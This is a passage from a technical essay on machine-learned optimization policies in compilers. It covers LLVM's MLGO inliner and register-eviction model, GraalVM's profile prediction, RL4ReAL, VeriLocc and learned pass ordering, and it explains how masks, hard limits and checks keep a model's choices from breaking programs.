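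These percentages are for the application the policies were trained on. An inliner has to work on code its developers have never seen, so the team also tried the policies on three other internal applications, the Clang compiler and a standard set of benchmark programs. All three policies reduced size to some extent. Four months later, the team repeated the test with newer versions of the applications and LLVM. The savings had shrunk somewhat but were still worthwhile.

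The averages include some programs that got bigger. In Trofin's 2020 proposal, an earlier model shrank 13 of 19 benchmark programs by up to 3.2% and enlarged the other six by up to 2.3%, making the whole set only 0.7% smaller. The same model made `opt`, one of LLVM's own tools, 6.3% smaller. Hand-written heuristics also do badly on some programs, but results vary enough that a team can't assume its own code will shrink by the average amount.

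On a large module, using the model made inlining take 10% longer, mostly because of feature collection. Inlining accounts for 10–15% of compile time, so the total rose by about 1%. The compiler binary grew by 115 kilobytes, or 0.08%.

### Keeping the policy contained

In *ML Guided Optimizations (‘MLGO’)*, a lecture on the framework, Trofin says that a compiler must be deterministic, timely and correct, and calls these requirements "antithetic to ML". Separating legality from profitability ensures correctness, as long as LLVM's own code is correct. Determinism and timeliness needed further engineering.

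Trofin and colleagues ruled out letting the model learn while it compiles users' code, because the same file could then compile differently from one day to the next. Build systems depend on determinism (identical output for identical input) when they reuse saved compilation results for unchanged files. Engineers train the model separately and fix its weights before building it into the compiler, so users don't need to install machine learning software or train anything themselves.

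In one of LLVM's looser arrangements for training, the compiler sends the features to a separate program and waits for a decision. That program could be slow or never reply, which would break the condition that the policy is contained. According to LLVM's guide, the developers do not envision using this arrangement in production.

Timeliness also depends on what the model's decisions do to the rest of the compiler. Consider this chain of functions:

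```c
unsigned f0(unsigned x) { return x * x + 1; }
unsigned f1(unsigned x) { return f0(f0(x)); }
unsigned f2(unsigned x) { return f1(f1(x)); }
/* ... and so on, up to f30 */
```

If the policy inlines every call, `f1` ends up with two copies of the body of `f0`, `f2` with four, and `f30` with 2³⁰, which is more than a billion. Each decision is legal, and the resulting program would refine the original, but the compiler would run out of time or memory long before producing it.

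The hard limit on growth prevents this. LLVM records the size of the module's IR before inlining starts and compares it with the current size after each inlined call. By default, once the module has more than doubled in size, LLVM stops using the model and inlines only where the programmer made inlining mandatory. In the example, this would happen before the inliner reached `f10`. The limit is crude because it also blocks any good decisions the model would have made later, but it works regardless of why the policy failed.

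The team also gave up on making the policy readable. Earlier researchers had learned inlining heuristics as decision trees, partly so that engineers could understand and maintain them. Trofin and colleagues thought that keeping a heuristic readable limits how many features it can use, so they treated the network as a black box. This would be much harder to accept if the network could affect correctness. Because it can't, the worst an engineer should have to explain is an oversized program or a slow compilation.

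Engineers still have to fix such cases. The 2021 paper suggests adding the troublesome code to the training set and retraining, then looking for a missing feature, and calling in a machine learning specialist if neither helps. If a release is waiting, engineers can return to an earlier model or use the hand-written heuristic for the affected module. At the time, the authors had little experience with these steps and based their advice on other fields.

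### Use in production

According to Trofin's lecture, Google adopted learned inlining in about 2020 for Fuchsia, an operating system for some of its home devices, and in mid-2022 for Chrome on Android. It also used the inliner for cloud software that has to fit in a boot partition of fixed size. In 2022 it began using a separate model, which helps with register allocation, for services such as Search. In a post from that year, Trofin and colleagues reported that the inliner had made Fuchsia's C++ code 6.3% smaller. In the panel discussion *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*, Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues mention savings of up to 20%, presumably the best case.

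The inliner was still in production in October 2025, when Chen and colleagues listed Chrome on mobile devices, Fuchsia and the Google Search app for Android as users. In their newer project, a language model writes inlining heuristics as ordinary code, which they compared with the neural network. They tested a two-year-old network, without retraining it, on several monthly versions of a program. Across more than ten production applications, the neural model reduced size by 8.52% on average, about the same as their new heuristic. Google was measuring its own software, but the results suggest that a trained policy can stay useful for much longer than the four months of the original test.

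An old model can stay in use partly because LLVM lets the compiler provide more features than the model takes as input. According to LLVM's guide, the compiler fills in the extra values, but the model never receives them. Developers can therefore add a feature first and train a model that uses it later.

LLVM uses a hand-written inlining heuristic by default, so most users don't have the learned inliner. Anyone who wants the model has to build LLVM with it and then turn it on. Google's ml-compiler-opt repository, which holds the training software, offers pretrained models that the build process can download. The repository was still active in 2026, and Google's change log for that year includes new support for imitation learning and evolution strategies.

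The model's inputs have grown since 2021. In *Enhancing MLGO Inlining with IR2Vec Embeddings*, VenkataKeerthy (2025) counts 32 hand-picked features and adds embeddings, which are lists of numbers, learned from examples, that represent pieces of code. Trofin and colleagues had decided against embeddings in 2021 to save time and memory. VenkataKeerthy trained new policies on about 50,000 modules, with embeddings for both the caller and the callee. According to LLVM's abstract for the talk, these policies made some internal programs up to 4% smaller than the existing learned inliner did.

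VenkataKeerthy also points out that embeddings can tolerate mistakes that optimizations can't. To move an instruction past a write to memory, for example, a compiler must prove that the write doesn't affect the instruction, so its analyses have to treat any possible effect as real. An analysis that only feeds the model can use a reasonable guess instead, since a wrong guess can't lead to an illegal decision.

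Inlining for speed has been harder because running benchmarks after every change to a policy takes too long and gives noisy results. In Doerfert and colleagues' panel, Amir Ashouri of Huawei described a version of MLGO that trains one model to predict how much faster a function will run after inlining, then uses its predictions as rewards for the inlining policy. The prediction model learned from more than 300,000 inlining configurations, and the policy then trained for over a million iterations in a few days. Three years later, Chen and colleagues still described neural networks as difficult to use for this purpose, because the performance of software in a data centre is hard to model.

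The same panel gives a little evidence about bugs in the compiler code that these models rely on. Aiden Grossman, who was working on the register allocation model, reported that training on the code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, had exposed several new bugs in the compiler and in the linker, which joins separately compiled files into one program. The random priority functions in Stephenson's experiments had probably exposed such bugs too.

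### Learned profiles in GraalVM

Oracle's GraalVM, which can compile Java programs to machine code before they run, uses machine learning at an earlier stage, to predict a program's profile from its code. A profile records how often each part of a program ran in a trial, and many compilers make better decisions when they have one. Predicting the profile avoids the extra work of collecting it. According to GraalVM's documentation, a model called GraalSP makes the prediction by default, and users can choose a neural network called GraalNN instead.

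The model supplies estimates that the compiler's existing algorithms use to decide which calls to inline and how to arrange the code. Those algorithms can change without a new model, and GraalVM made a different inlining algorithm the default in August 2026 (GraalVM, 2026).

*GraalNN* (2025) describes a network that is more closely connected with inlining. It first predicts how each function behaves on average, then refines the prediction for each copy the compiler inlines, since a branch that goes either way in general may nearly always go the same way for a particular caller.

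A wrong prediction should be no more dangerous here than in LLVM. Even a profile from a real trial run doesn't guarantee how the next run will behave, because the user may supply completely different input. A compiler that used profiles to decide which transformations were legal would therefore already be broken, even without machine learning.

Oracle reports that GraalSP makes programs about 6% faster on three sets of benchmarks, and that GraalNN makes microservices (small programs that work together over a network) about 7.9% faster. The GraalNN paper reports a 10.13% speedup on a different set of benchmarks. The benchmarks differ too much to show how much GraalNN improves on GraalSP, but the paper reports an advantage of more than 2.5% over earlier methods of predicting profiles.

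## Register allocation: eviction and masked choices

Register allocation is harder to restrict to semantics-preserving choices than inlining is, because most ways of assigning variables to registers would break the program, whereas the compiler can legally either inline a call or leave it alone.

This short program shows the problem. `input` and `output` stand for single instructions.

```text
1  x = input()
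2  c = input()
3  a = x + c
4  output(a)
5  b = x * c
6  output(b)
7  output(x)
8  output(c)
```

A variable's live range is the stretch of code from where it gets its value to its last use. The variable `x` is live on lines 1 to 7, `c` on 2 to 8, `a` on 3 to 4 and `b` on 5 to 6. Two variables interfere if their live ranges overlap, and interfering variables can't share a register. Here every pair interferes except `a` and `b`.

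A machine with three registers allows 3⁴ = 81 ways to assign the four variables. Only 3! = 6 of these are correct, because `x`, `c` and `a` need three different registers and `b` has to share with `a`. In the earlier inlining example, all eight combinations of answers were correct. *RL4ReAL* (VenkataKeerthy, Jain and colleagues, 2023) draws the same contrast, arguing that an allocator's constraints do not allow approximation.

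An allocator can also get stuck without making a mistake. Suppose it has put `a` in R1, `b` in R2 and `c` in R3. No interfering variables share a register, but there is nothing left for `x`. The allocator has three main remedies:

- It can spill `x`, keeping it in memory. This adds a store after line 1 and up to three loads, before lines 3, 5 and 7.
- It can split the live range of `x`, keeping it in R2 until line 4 and then copying it to R1, which `a` no longer needs. This adds one instruction.
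- It can evict `b` from R2, give R2 to `x`, and look for another place for `b`. R1 is free by line 5, so `b` fits there and the program needs no extra instructions.

All three preserve the program's behaviour if the compiler carries them out correctly, so the choice among them depends on profitability. Researchers have tried using models for anything from this one choice to the entire register assignment.

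### Choosing what to evict in LLVM

LLVM's learned policy makes only the eviction decision. The default allocator, Greedy, takes live ranges from a queue and gives each one a register if one is free. Otherwise, it considers evicting another range, then splitting or spilling the current one. An evicted range goes back into the queue. The hand-written eviction rule, in *RegAllocEvictionAdvisor.cpp*, mostly compares spill weights, which estimate how much keeping a value in memory would slow the program, and a range may evict one with a lower weight.

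The learned version, in LLVM's *MLRegAllocEvictAdvisor.cpp*, replaces this comparison with a model. For each physical register that could hold the new range, LLVM fills in a column of 20 numbers describing the ranges now in that register, including how often the program reads and writes them and how often the surrounding code runs. One of the numbers is the weight from the hand-written rule, so this model, like the inlining model, still draws on the old heuristic. A final column describes the new range, and one more number gives how much of the queue remains.

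The model returns the position of one column. For `x` in the example, it could evict `a`, `b`, or `c`, or evict nothing and leave LLVM to split or spill `x`.

The first number in each column is the action mask, which is 1 if the model may choose that column and 0 if it may not. LLVM leaves it at 0 for a register in any of these cases:

- The conflict is with a use of the register that the compiler cannot move. For example, x86's 32-bit division always leaves its results in two particular registers.
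- The register holds a range left over from earlier spilling, which LLVM can no longer split or spill.
- LLVM has temporarily fixed the range in place while it tries a last-resort rearrangement.
- Ten or more ranges conflict with the new one, in which case LLVM gives up on the register to save compile time.

A spilled value still needs a register briefly when an instruction uses it. LLVM can't spill that short live range again, so it sometimes has to evict another value to make room. In such cases, it masks out the option of evicting nothing. If no register is available for eviction, it doesn't run the model.

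LLVM relies on the model to always return a position whose mask is 1. A comment in the source states this requirement, but LLVM checks it only with assertions, which release builds of the compiler normally leave out. The part of the model that applies the mask therefore belongs to the trusted base. The inliner avoids this problem because it can interpret any integer as yes or no.

A model that chose a masked position would probably not cause a miscompilation directly. LLVM's list holds a "no register" placeholder at each masked position, so the choice would most likely lead to a missed eviction, or to a failed compilation if LLVM had to evict something. Choosing a position beyond the end of the list would be worse, because LLVM would read unrelated memory. A run-time check that fell back to the hand-written rule when the choice was invalid would remove both risks with very little overhead.

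Brevdo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *[RFC] MLGO for Regalloc*, reported that the learned policy let selected Google data-centre applications handle 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second. The gains are small, but LLVM was already optimizing these programs across source files and using profiles from real runs. Trofin and colleagues later wrote that the improvement had lasted for months after deployment. Google chose the applications, so the figures do not show what other software would gain.

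### Stopping endless evictions

A series of legal evictions can repeat forever, so the allocator never finishes. Suppose that `x` evicts `c` from R3. When the allocator returns to `c`, no register is free, so `c` evicts `x`, which then evicts `c` again, and so on.

LLVM prevents this with cascade numbers. The first time a range evicts another, LLVM gives both the next unused number. After that, a range may evict only ranges with a lower number or no number. In the example, `x` and `c` both get number 1, so `c` can't evict `x`. If `c` instead evicts `a` from R1, `a` can move to R2 because it doesn't overlap with `b`, and every variable has a register.

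Each eviction under this rule raises the evicted range's number, and there can't be more numbers than live ranges. In a function with *n* live ranges, LLVM can therefore evict each range at most *n* times, for a total of at most *n*² evictions. This bound holds for any policy, except when LLVM lets a range that it can't spill break the rule as a last resort.

However, *n*² is 100 million for a function with 10,000 live ranges. In December 2024, Grossman (2024), in *[MLGO] Add Threshold to Prevent Pathological Compile Time Cases*, reported that a newly deployed model sometimes evicted ranges back and forth, which used a lot of compile time. As a stopgap, he added a limit based on cascade numbers, initially set to 20.

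Cascade numbers did not reliably show how often LLVM had evicted a range. In some very large functions, the new limit masked every register, so the model had to give up on the range that needed one. The following month, Grossman (2025), in *[MLGO] Count LR Evictions Rather than Relying on Cascade* replaced the cascade numbers with a direct count of evictions. LLVM now stops the model from evicting a range that it has already evicted more than 100 times, unless the new range cannot be spilled. A comment beside the check warns that the model "could be adversarial".

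This problem resembles the runaway growth that a bad inlining policy can cause, and the fix is also a hard limit that does not depend on the model. The training reward did little to discourage the problem. According to Trofin and colleagues, the reward was based on how much the allocator reduced inefficiencies such as extra loads and stores in the finished program. A policy could therefore score well while making the compiler very slow.

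### RL4ReAL and the legal set

RL4ReAL, a system by VenkataKeerthy and colleagues, uses four learned agents to control much more of the allocator. The first picks the next variable, the second decides whether to split its live range or give it a register, the third picks where to split, and the fourth picks the register.

The system works on an interference graph, which has a node for each variable and an edge between each pair that interferes. Assigning registers then becomes a matter of colouring the nodes so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. The agent that picks a register for variable *v* must satisfy three constraints:

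- **Type.** T(v) is the set of registers of the kind that *v* needs, such as 32-bit general-purpose registers.
- **Congruence.** C(v) leaves out any register that belongs to the same physical register as one that another variable occupies during the live range of *v*. On x86, for example, `eax` is the lower half of `rax`, so the two can't hold separate values.
- **Interference.** I(v) leaves out every register already assigned to a neighbour of *v* in the graph.

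The legal set is their intersection:

legal(v) = T(v) ∩ C(v) ∩ I(v)

If the set contains any registers, the agent must pick one of them. If it is empty, the agent must spill *v*.

The congruence constraint is slightly stricter than the hardware requires. It treats `al` and `ah` as conflicting because both are part of `ax`, although they are separate bytes. This can waste a register but can't produce an incorrect program.

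In the four-variable program, all the variables have the same type and the three registers are physically separate, so only interference removes options. Suppose that the agents take the variables in the order `a`, `b`, `c`, `x`:

| Step | Variable | Neighbours with registers | Mask for R1, R2, R3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a` | none | 1, 1, 1 | R1 |
| 2 | `b` | none | 1, 1, 1 | R2 |
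| 3 | `c` | `a` in R1, `b` in R2 | 0, 0, 1 | R3 |
| 4 | `x` | `a` in R1, `b` in R2, `c` in R3 | 0, 0, 0 | spill |

The mistake is at step 2, where the mask allows all three registers but only R1 avoids a spill later. With R1, the run continues like this:

| Step | Variable | Neighbours with registers | Mask for R1, R2, R3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | `b` | none | 1, 1, 1 | R1 |
| 3 | `c` | `a` and `b` in R1 | 0, 1, 1 | R2 |
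| 4 | `x` | `a` and `b` in R1, `c` in R2 | 0, 0, 1 | R3 |

An agent that picked at random among the choices the mask allows would avoid the spill one time in three. It would produce none of the 75 incorrect assignments, because each new variable gets a register that none of its neighbours has.

The mask also rules out some useful choices. In the first run, the agent might have done better to spill `b`, which the program uses only once, and save a register for `x`, but the rule allows a spill only when the legal set is empty. The agent that orders the variables can partly make up for this by starting with the variables that would slow the program most if spilled.

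### What the mask leaves unproved

Splitting a live range changes the code, so a mask over registers is not enough to make it safe. If RL4ReAL splits *v* into *v′* and *v″*, it has to insert copies so that every later use reads the right one, whichever path the program takes. The paper gives an algorithm for this but does not prove it sound, saying only that soundness "can easily be proved" because the algorithm builds on earlier work.

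In the published pseudocode, after a split in a block B, the algorithm copies *v″* back into *v′* in blocks where a path through B joins a path that avoided it. *v″* has no value on the path that avoided B, so the copy, as written, would overwrite a good value with a meaningless one, which matters if the program needs *v′* again. The actual implementation may place the copy somewhere safer, but a proof would have to cover this case.

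RL4ReAL's correctness also depends on a lot of code outside the mask. The agents run in a separate Python program, which keeps the interference graph up to date and sends LLVM the finished assignment. An error in that program, or in how LLVM applies the assignment, could make the compiled code incorrect even if the agents made only choices the masks allowed.

In the experiments, of the 26 benchmark programs that the researchers chose for x86, four failed to compile and four failed when run. The researchers attribute the failures to engineering and integration problems but give no details. A miscompilation can show up as a run-time failure, so these results do not show that the whole system preserves semantics.

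### RL4ReAL against LLVM's allocators

The researchers compared RL4ReAL with three of LLVM's allocators: Basic, a simple one; PBQP, which uses a mathematical solver; and Greedy. They trained one version with rewards for individual decisions and another with an extra reward for matching or beating Greedy's estimated speed on the whole function. The table shows the average time saved per program compared with Basic:

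| Processor | Programs | PBQP | Greedy | RL4ReAL, individual rewards | RL4ReAL, extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x86 | 18 | −3.9 s | 21.7 s | 18.7 s | 16.5 s |
| AArch64 (ARM) | 16 | 5.3 s | 19.1 s | not reported | 18.4 s |

The x86 programs took about 333 seconds on average with Basic, so the better version of RL4ReAL was within 1% of Greedy overall. That version beat Greedy on five of the 18 programs, and the version with the extra reward did so on six. On AArch64, RL4ReAL beat Greedy on seven of the 16 programs.

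Results for individual programs varied more. The x86 program `hmmer` ran 37.6 seconds slower with the extra-reward version than with Basic, and retraining on `hmmer`'s busiest functions cut the gap by 10 seconds. On one function in a compression program, however, Greedy was about 51% slower than Basic, while RL4ReAL was about 5% slower.

The results are less secure than they look, for two reasons. RL4ReAL handled only functions with 120 to 500 nodes in the interference graph and left the rest to Greedy, so the two allocators produced some of the same code. The training functions came from SPEC CPU 2017, a benchmark collection that supplied half of the x86 test programs. Still, matching an allocator that experts have tuned for years is a good result for a learned system, and it shows that such a system can perform well under strict masks.

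LLVM has not adopted RL4ReAL's agents, but LLVM now includes MIR2Vec, the method that the project developed for turning machine-level code into embeddings.

### Predicting first and repairing afterwards

A model can also colour the whole graph without a mask, leaving ordinary code to fix its mistakes. In *Deep Learning-based Hybrid Graph-Coloring Algorithm for Register Allocation*, Das, Ahmad and Venkataramanan (2019) used an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time, to read each node's list of neighbours and output a colour for the node. They trained it on about 10,000 random graphs of up to 100 nodes, each with a colouring that used the fewest possible colours.

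They found it difficult to build the rule about neighbours into the network. On about 7,600 test graphs, an average of 12% of edges joined two nodes of the same colour. The correction step goes through these invalid edges one at a time:

1. It looks for an existing colour that no neighbour of the first node has, and recolours that node if it finds one.
2. If that fails, it tries the second node.
3. If both fail, it gives the first node a new colour.

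In the four-variable example, suppose the network puts `x` and `b` in R1, `c` in R2 and `a` in R3. The edge between `x` and `b` is invalid. The neighbours of `x` already use all three registers, so the correction step can't move `x`. But the neighbours of `b` are only in R1 and R2, so the correction step moves `b` to R3 and the assignment becomes correct.

The correction step works for any prediction. A recoloured node always gets a colour that none of its neighbours has, so each repair removes at least one invalid edge and creates no new ones. The network therefore doesn't need to be trusted, as long as the graph and the correction code are correct.

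But the repair can add back many of the colours the network seemed to save. For one function in the `mcf` benchmark, the network used 8 colours where Greedy used 19 registers, but the repair raised the total to 19. About 70% of the test graphs needed at most three more colours than the minimum, and about 9% needed six to ten more. If the total exceeds the number of registers, the compiler has to spill.

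Das and colleagues compared the number of colours their method used with the number of registers Greedy used on five benchmarks. Their method used about 2% to 7% fewer on four benchmarks and about 5% more on the fifth. The comparison favours their method because the method could give the same colour to values that need different kinds of registers. They had not connected it to LLVM's code generator, so they could not measure whether programs ran faster.

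### A language model with a solver

*VeriLocc* (Jin, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses a 7-billion-parameter language model to allocate registers for GPU programs. The model takes a simplified version of the machine-level code as input and outputs the entire assignment. An SMT solver then checks that each variable keeps the same register, that variables with overlapping lifetimes have different registers, and that the assignment fits the hardware. If the check fails, the model generates another assignment, up to a fixed number of attempts.

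The researchers tested the system on matrix multiplication and attention, which take up most of the computing time in large language models. When it was trained on data from a single manufacturer's processors, its first answer passed the check in over 99% of matrix multiplication cases and about 96% of attention cases. When it was trained on data from both Nvidia and AMD, the figure for attention fell to 86%. In about 10% of cases the system found no valid assignment within 100 attempts, so a compiler would need an ordinary allocator to fall back on.

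Longer programs are harder because one invalid register choice makes the whole assignment invalid. A model that got each variable right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would get all the variables in a 200-variable program right only about 82% of the time. A mask prevents these errors by removing invalid registers before the model chooses.

Letting the model propose a complete assignment may still be worthwhile. In one case study on an AMD processor, VeriLocc's matrix multiplication ran 11.6% faster than the version in AMD's hand-tuned library. That is a far larger gain than LLVM's eviction model achieved, but it comes from a single, highly specialized program, and the test cases were variations on the two operations the model was trained on.

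### What each design has to trust

The four designs differ in what the model can do and in what stops a bad choice from becoming a bad program:

| Design | What the model chooses | What should keep the result legal | Cost of a bad model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM's eviction policy | which register to clear, if any | Greedy's allocation code and the mask | more spills, slower compilation |
| RL4ReAL | order, split points and registers | a mask at each choice, correct placement of copies | more spills and copies |
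| Das and colleagues | a colour for every variable | the correction step | more colours, and so more spills |
| VeriLocc | the entire assignment | the solver's check | repeated attempts, possibly no result |

LLVM's policy adds the least new code to the trusted base, because Greedy still carries out every assignment. RL4ReAL adds the code that computes the legal sets and places the copies. In the other two, the network's output need not be trusted, but the repair step or check must be correct.

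All four designs also rely on the compiler to compute live ranges correctly. Suppose a bug ended the live range of `x` at line 5, although line 7 still uses `x`. The compiler would then find no conflict between `x` and `b`, and each design could put both in the same register. The program would print `b` at line 7 instead of `x`, even though the model had made only permitted choices.

CompCert's verified validator would catch this error because it compares the program before and after allocation, without relying on the allocator's live ranges.

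## Choosing pass sequences and compiler flags

An inlining or eviction policy makes small decisions inside a single pass. A policy can also choose which passes the compiler runs, in what order and with what settings. Each action is then an entire pass, so the result is safe only if every available pass works correctly on whatever code the earlier passes produce.

Order matters because one pass can create work for another. This function never needs the value of `t`:

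```c
int h(int n) {
    int flag = 0;
    int t = n * n;
    if (flag)
        return t;
    return n;
}
```

Dead code elimination deletes calculations whose results the program never uses. Constant propagation replaces `flag` with 0 and deletes the branch that can never run. If dead code elimination runs first, it keeps the multiplication because the first `return` appears to use it. If constant propagation runs first, dead code elimination can then delete the multiplication. Both orders give a correct program, but the second gives a smaller one.

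Most users leave this problem, known as phase ordering, to the compiler's fixed sequences, such as `-O3` for speed and `-Oz` for size. The `-O3` sequence of LLVM 3.9 has 172 steps, made up of 72 different passes, according to *Improving OpenCL Performance by Specializing Compiler Phase Selection and Ordering* (Nobre, Reis and Cardoso, 2018). No single sequence is best for every program, so researchers have tried to train policies that choose one for each program.

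### CompilerGym

Cummins, Wasti and colleagues (2021), in *CompilerGym*, describe a toolkit that lets a learning program control a compiler one step at a time. A session goes like this:

1. The researcher picks a program to compile, a way of describing it and a reward. CompilerGym loads the program and returns the first description, for example a list of 56 numbers that count features such as branches and memory accesses.
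2. The policy picks an action.
3. The compiler applies the action to the program.
4. CompilerGym returns a new description and a reward, such as the number of instructions that the action removed.
5. The policy picks its next action or stops.

The compiler runs in a separate process and exchanges messages with the policy, so the policy can't reach the compiler's memory. The separation also lets training continue when the compiler crashes or hangs.

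CompilerGym came with three sets of actions. For LLVM, the policy chooses from 124 passes and can repeat or omit any of them, in a sequence of any length. There are 124⁴⁵, or about 10⁹⁴, possible sequences of 45 passes.

For GCC, the other widely used open-source compiler, the policy sets command-line options. Version 11.2 has 502 options, which consist of a choice among six general optimization levels, 242 flags that turn individual features on or off, and 260 parameters, most of which take a number. Together the options allow about 10⁴⁴⁶¹ combinations.

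The third set concerns loops on a graphics processor (GPU). The policy moves a cursor through a nest of loops, changes the size of the loop under the cursor, and decides whether to spread its iterations over parallel threads. If the sizes don't divide evenly, the tool adds code for the remainder. For instance, a loop over ten elements in groups of four becomes two full groups and one group of two. The example task adds two arrays element by element, so no iteration depends on another and every arrangement gives the same answer. A simple search over thread counts and loop sizes reached 73.5% of the GPU's theoretical peak speed, about the same as the machine learning library PyTorch.

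### How badly a policy can choose

To see whether policies carry over to unfamiliar code, CompilerGym's developers trained four reinforcement learning algorithms on output from Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs for testing compilers. Each policy chose 45 passes per program from a reduced list of 42 and earned rewards for making the code smaller. The developers then tested the policies on 50 programs from each of 14 collections and compared the results with `-Oz`. A score above 1 means that the policy beat `-Oz`. The table shows some of the scores for PPO, the algorithm that the MLGO team used for inlining:

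| Test programs | PPO | Best of the other three algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Csmith (new programs) | 1.245 | 1.144 |
| CHStone | 1.014 | 0.823 |
| MiBench | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Linux kernel | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| cBench | 0.964 | 0.814 |
| AnghaBench | 0.776 | 0.958 |
| llvm-stress | 0.097 | 0.838 |

As a ratio of code sizes, 1.245 means the PPO policy's output was about 20% smaller than `-Oz`'s, and 0.097 means it was about ten times larger. The llvm-stress programs are random LLVM IR, which presumably looks very different from the training set. The other algorithms did much less badly on these programs, so the unusual code alone does not explain PPO's failure.

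PPO policies trained on more realistic programs still did not beat `-Oz`, even on the kind of program they had trained on. One trained on code from GitHub scored 0.981 on other GitHub code, and another trained on code from TensorFlow, a machine learning library, scored 0.998 on similar code.

Xie, Stone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Compiler Pass Orders using Coreset and Normalized Value Prediction*, gave the policy far fewer options. They first searched for a few complete sequences that work well on most programs, then trained a policy to pick one of them. They report code 4.5% smaller on average than with `-Oz` over 4,683 unseen programs. But *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization* (2023) tested their trained model on a different set of programs, and the resulting code was larger overall than with `-Oz`. The model found better sequences than `-Oz` for some programs but did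 worse on too many others.

A compiler can avoid producing larger code than `-Oz` by compiling each program twice, once with the policy's sequence and once with `-Oz`, and keeping the smaller result. *Meta Large Language Model Compiler* (Cummins, Seeker and colleagues, 2024) tests this with LLM Compiler, a pair of language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that read a program's IR and write a list of passes. The larger model produced smaller code than `-Oz` on 61% of 2,398 test files and larger code on 12%, for an average saving of 4.88%. Keeping the smaller of the two results raised the saving to 5.26%.

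If the compiler also builds the program with `-Oz` and keeps the smaller result, even the worst policy can't make code larger than `-Oz` does. This requires only the extra compilation. The method is less reliable for speed, because the compiler would have to run both versions and the timings are noisy. It also doesn't protect against miscompilation, since an incorrect program may well be the smaller one.

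### Options that waive the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that every action refines the program, and some compiler options are not meant to do so. CompilerGym builds its GCC action set automatically from the compiler's help text, and the result includes `-Ofast`. This option lets GCC depart from the language standard to gain speed, mainly in floating-point arithmetic. For example, GCC may regroup additions as if they were exact. If `a` is 10²⁰, `b` is −10²⁰ and `c` is 1, then

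(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ = 0

The second result is 0 because a standard 64-bit floating-point number has only about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to −10²⁰ changes nothing. A programmer who selects `-Ofast` has decided that such differences are acceptable, but a learned policy selects it only because it improves the reward, which in CompilerGym's GCC environment is the size of the output.

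Pragmas, which are instructions to the compiler within the source code, can waive a legality check in the same way. Consider this loop:

```c
void fill(int *a, int k) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 4; i++)
        a[i + k] = a[i] + 1;
}
```

A compiler might try to vectorize the loop, which means handling several iterations with one instruction. Suppose that `a` holds five zeros and `k` is 1. Each iteration then uses the result of the one before, and the array ends up as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. A vectorized version handling all four iterations at once would read four zeros and produce 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. If `k` were 4 and the array longer, both versions would give the same result. Because `k` isn't known until the program runs, the compiler has to leave the loop alone or add a run-time test.

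GCC's `ivdep` pragma and the `assume_safety` option of Clang's loop pragma tell the compiler to assume that no iteration depends on another in this way. A programmer who knows how the rest of the program calls `fill` can judge whether that assumption holds, but a policy would insert the pragma without verifying it. Pragmas that only suggest how many iterations to group together are safer to offer, because the compiler still checks for dependences between iterations.

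LLVM's passes also need to be checked before a model can choose among them. Cummins and colleagues let LLM Compiler use 167 of the 346 pass arguments that LLVM's optimizer accepted. They excluded utilities that don't optimize anything and passes that don't preserve semantics, such as `internalize`, which marks functions as private to the file that contains them. A later pass may then delete a function that has no remaining uses in that file, even if another file calls it. `internalize` is useful when the compiler can see the whole program, but it is wrong for a single file from a larger program.

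### Bugs in trusted passes

Once engineers have removed such options, the remaining passes should all preserve semantics, but some contain bugs. *Isolating Compiler Bugs by Generating Effective Witness Programs with Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example from an old version, LLVM 3.4. The program contains this line:

```c
i = !a ? n : n / a;
```

The line divides by `a` only if `a` is not zero. But at `-O3`, a loop optimization introduced a division by zero, and the program crashed. LLVM's manual warns about this kind of error in its division example.

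Testers keep finding such bugs. Le, Afshari and Su tested GCC and LLVM by deleting code that a program does not execute on a given input and checking that the compiled program still behaves the same on that input. This led to 147 confirmed bug reports in eleven months. Le, Sun and Su spent another eleven months testing the parts of both compilers that optimize across files when linking, which had received less testing, and reported 37 bugs. Developers had confirmed 21 of them by the time of the paper.

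These counts show that bugs are common, but not how often a bug would affect a given program. They depend heavily on how hard the testers looked. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) traces compiler bugs to causes such as poorly documented rules for undefined behaviour and optimizations that mishandle corner cases. It concludes that bugs seem to be "a fact of life", and that compilers are under-tested even though they are in principle easy to test.

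The order of passes affects which compiler bugs a program triggers. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) describes a miscompilation in which LLVM correctly inlined one function into another, but a clean-up pass then introduced an error while simplifying the combined code, causing the program to calculate a wrong memory address. In *Isolating Compiler Bugs through Compilation Steps Analysis* (2025), the smallest set of options found to trigger one LLVM bug contained 34 options besides the faulty pass.

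As with inlining, a policy's own choices get far less testing than the compiler's standard ones. According to *CombCT Compiler Testing via Combinatorial Testing* (2026), most compiler bugs occur during optimization, especially with particular pass sequences, but testers have paid little attention to sequences. One exception is *Boosting Compiler Testing via Compiler Optimization Exploration*, whose method predicts which optimization settings are most likely to trigger bugs and found 17 previously unknown bugs in GCC and LLVM.

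### How often unusual sequences fail

Nobre and colleagues generated 10,000 random sequences of up to 256 LLVM passes, excluding passes that caused problems on their own, and used each sequence to compile 15 GPU benchmarks. The compiled program gave incorrect output in 13% of cases and produced no usable report in another 17%. In 3% of cases, LLVM failed to produce any optimized IR.

The 13% is the clearest sign of miscompilation, because the researchers compared the results with those of an unoptimized version on an ordinary processor and allowed differences of up to 1% for rounding. Some reports may be missing only because the program was too slow to finish in time. LLVM 3.9 dates from 2016, and a trained policy would not choose at random, so these figures do not show how often a current system would fail. But they are far too high for engineers to assume that every order of LLVM's passes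 is safe.

When the researchers ran each benchmark's best sequence on the other benchmarks, four combinations gave incorrect output, even though each sequence had passed validation on its own benchmark. Testing a sequence on one program therefore doesn't show that it is safe for another.

Cummins and colleagues faced the same problem when they prepared training data for LLM Compiler. For each program, they tried thousands of random pass lists and kept the one that gave the smallest output. They then removed passes that made no difference, which left an average of fewer than four passes per list.

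To catch faulty lists, they built a tool called PassListEval. It takes 164 small C++ programming exercises, each with a correct solution and a set of tests, and works as follows:

1. It compiles each solution with the candidate pass list.
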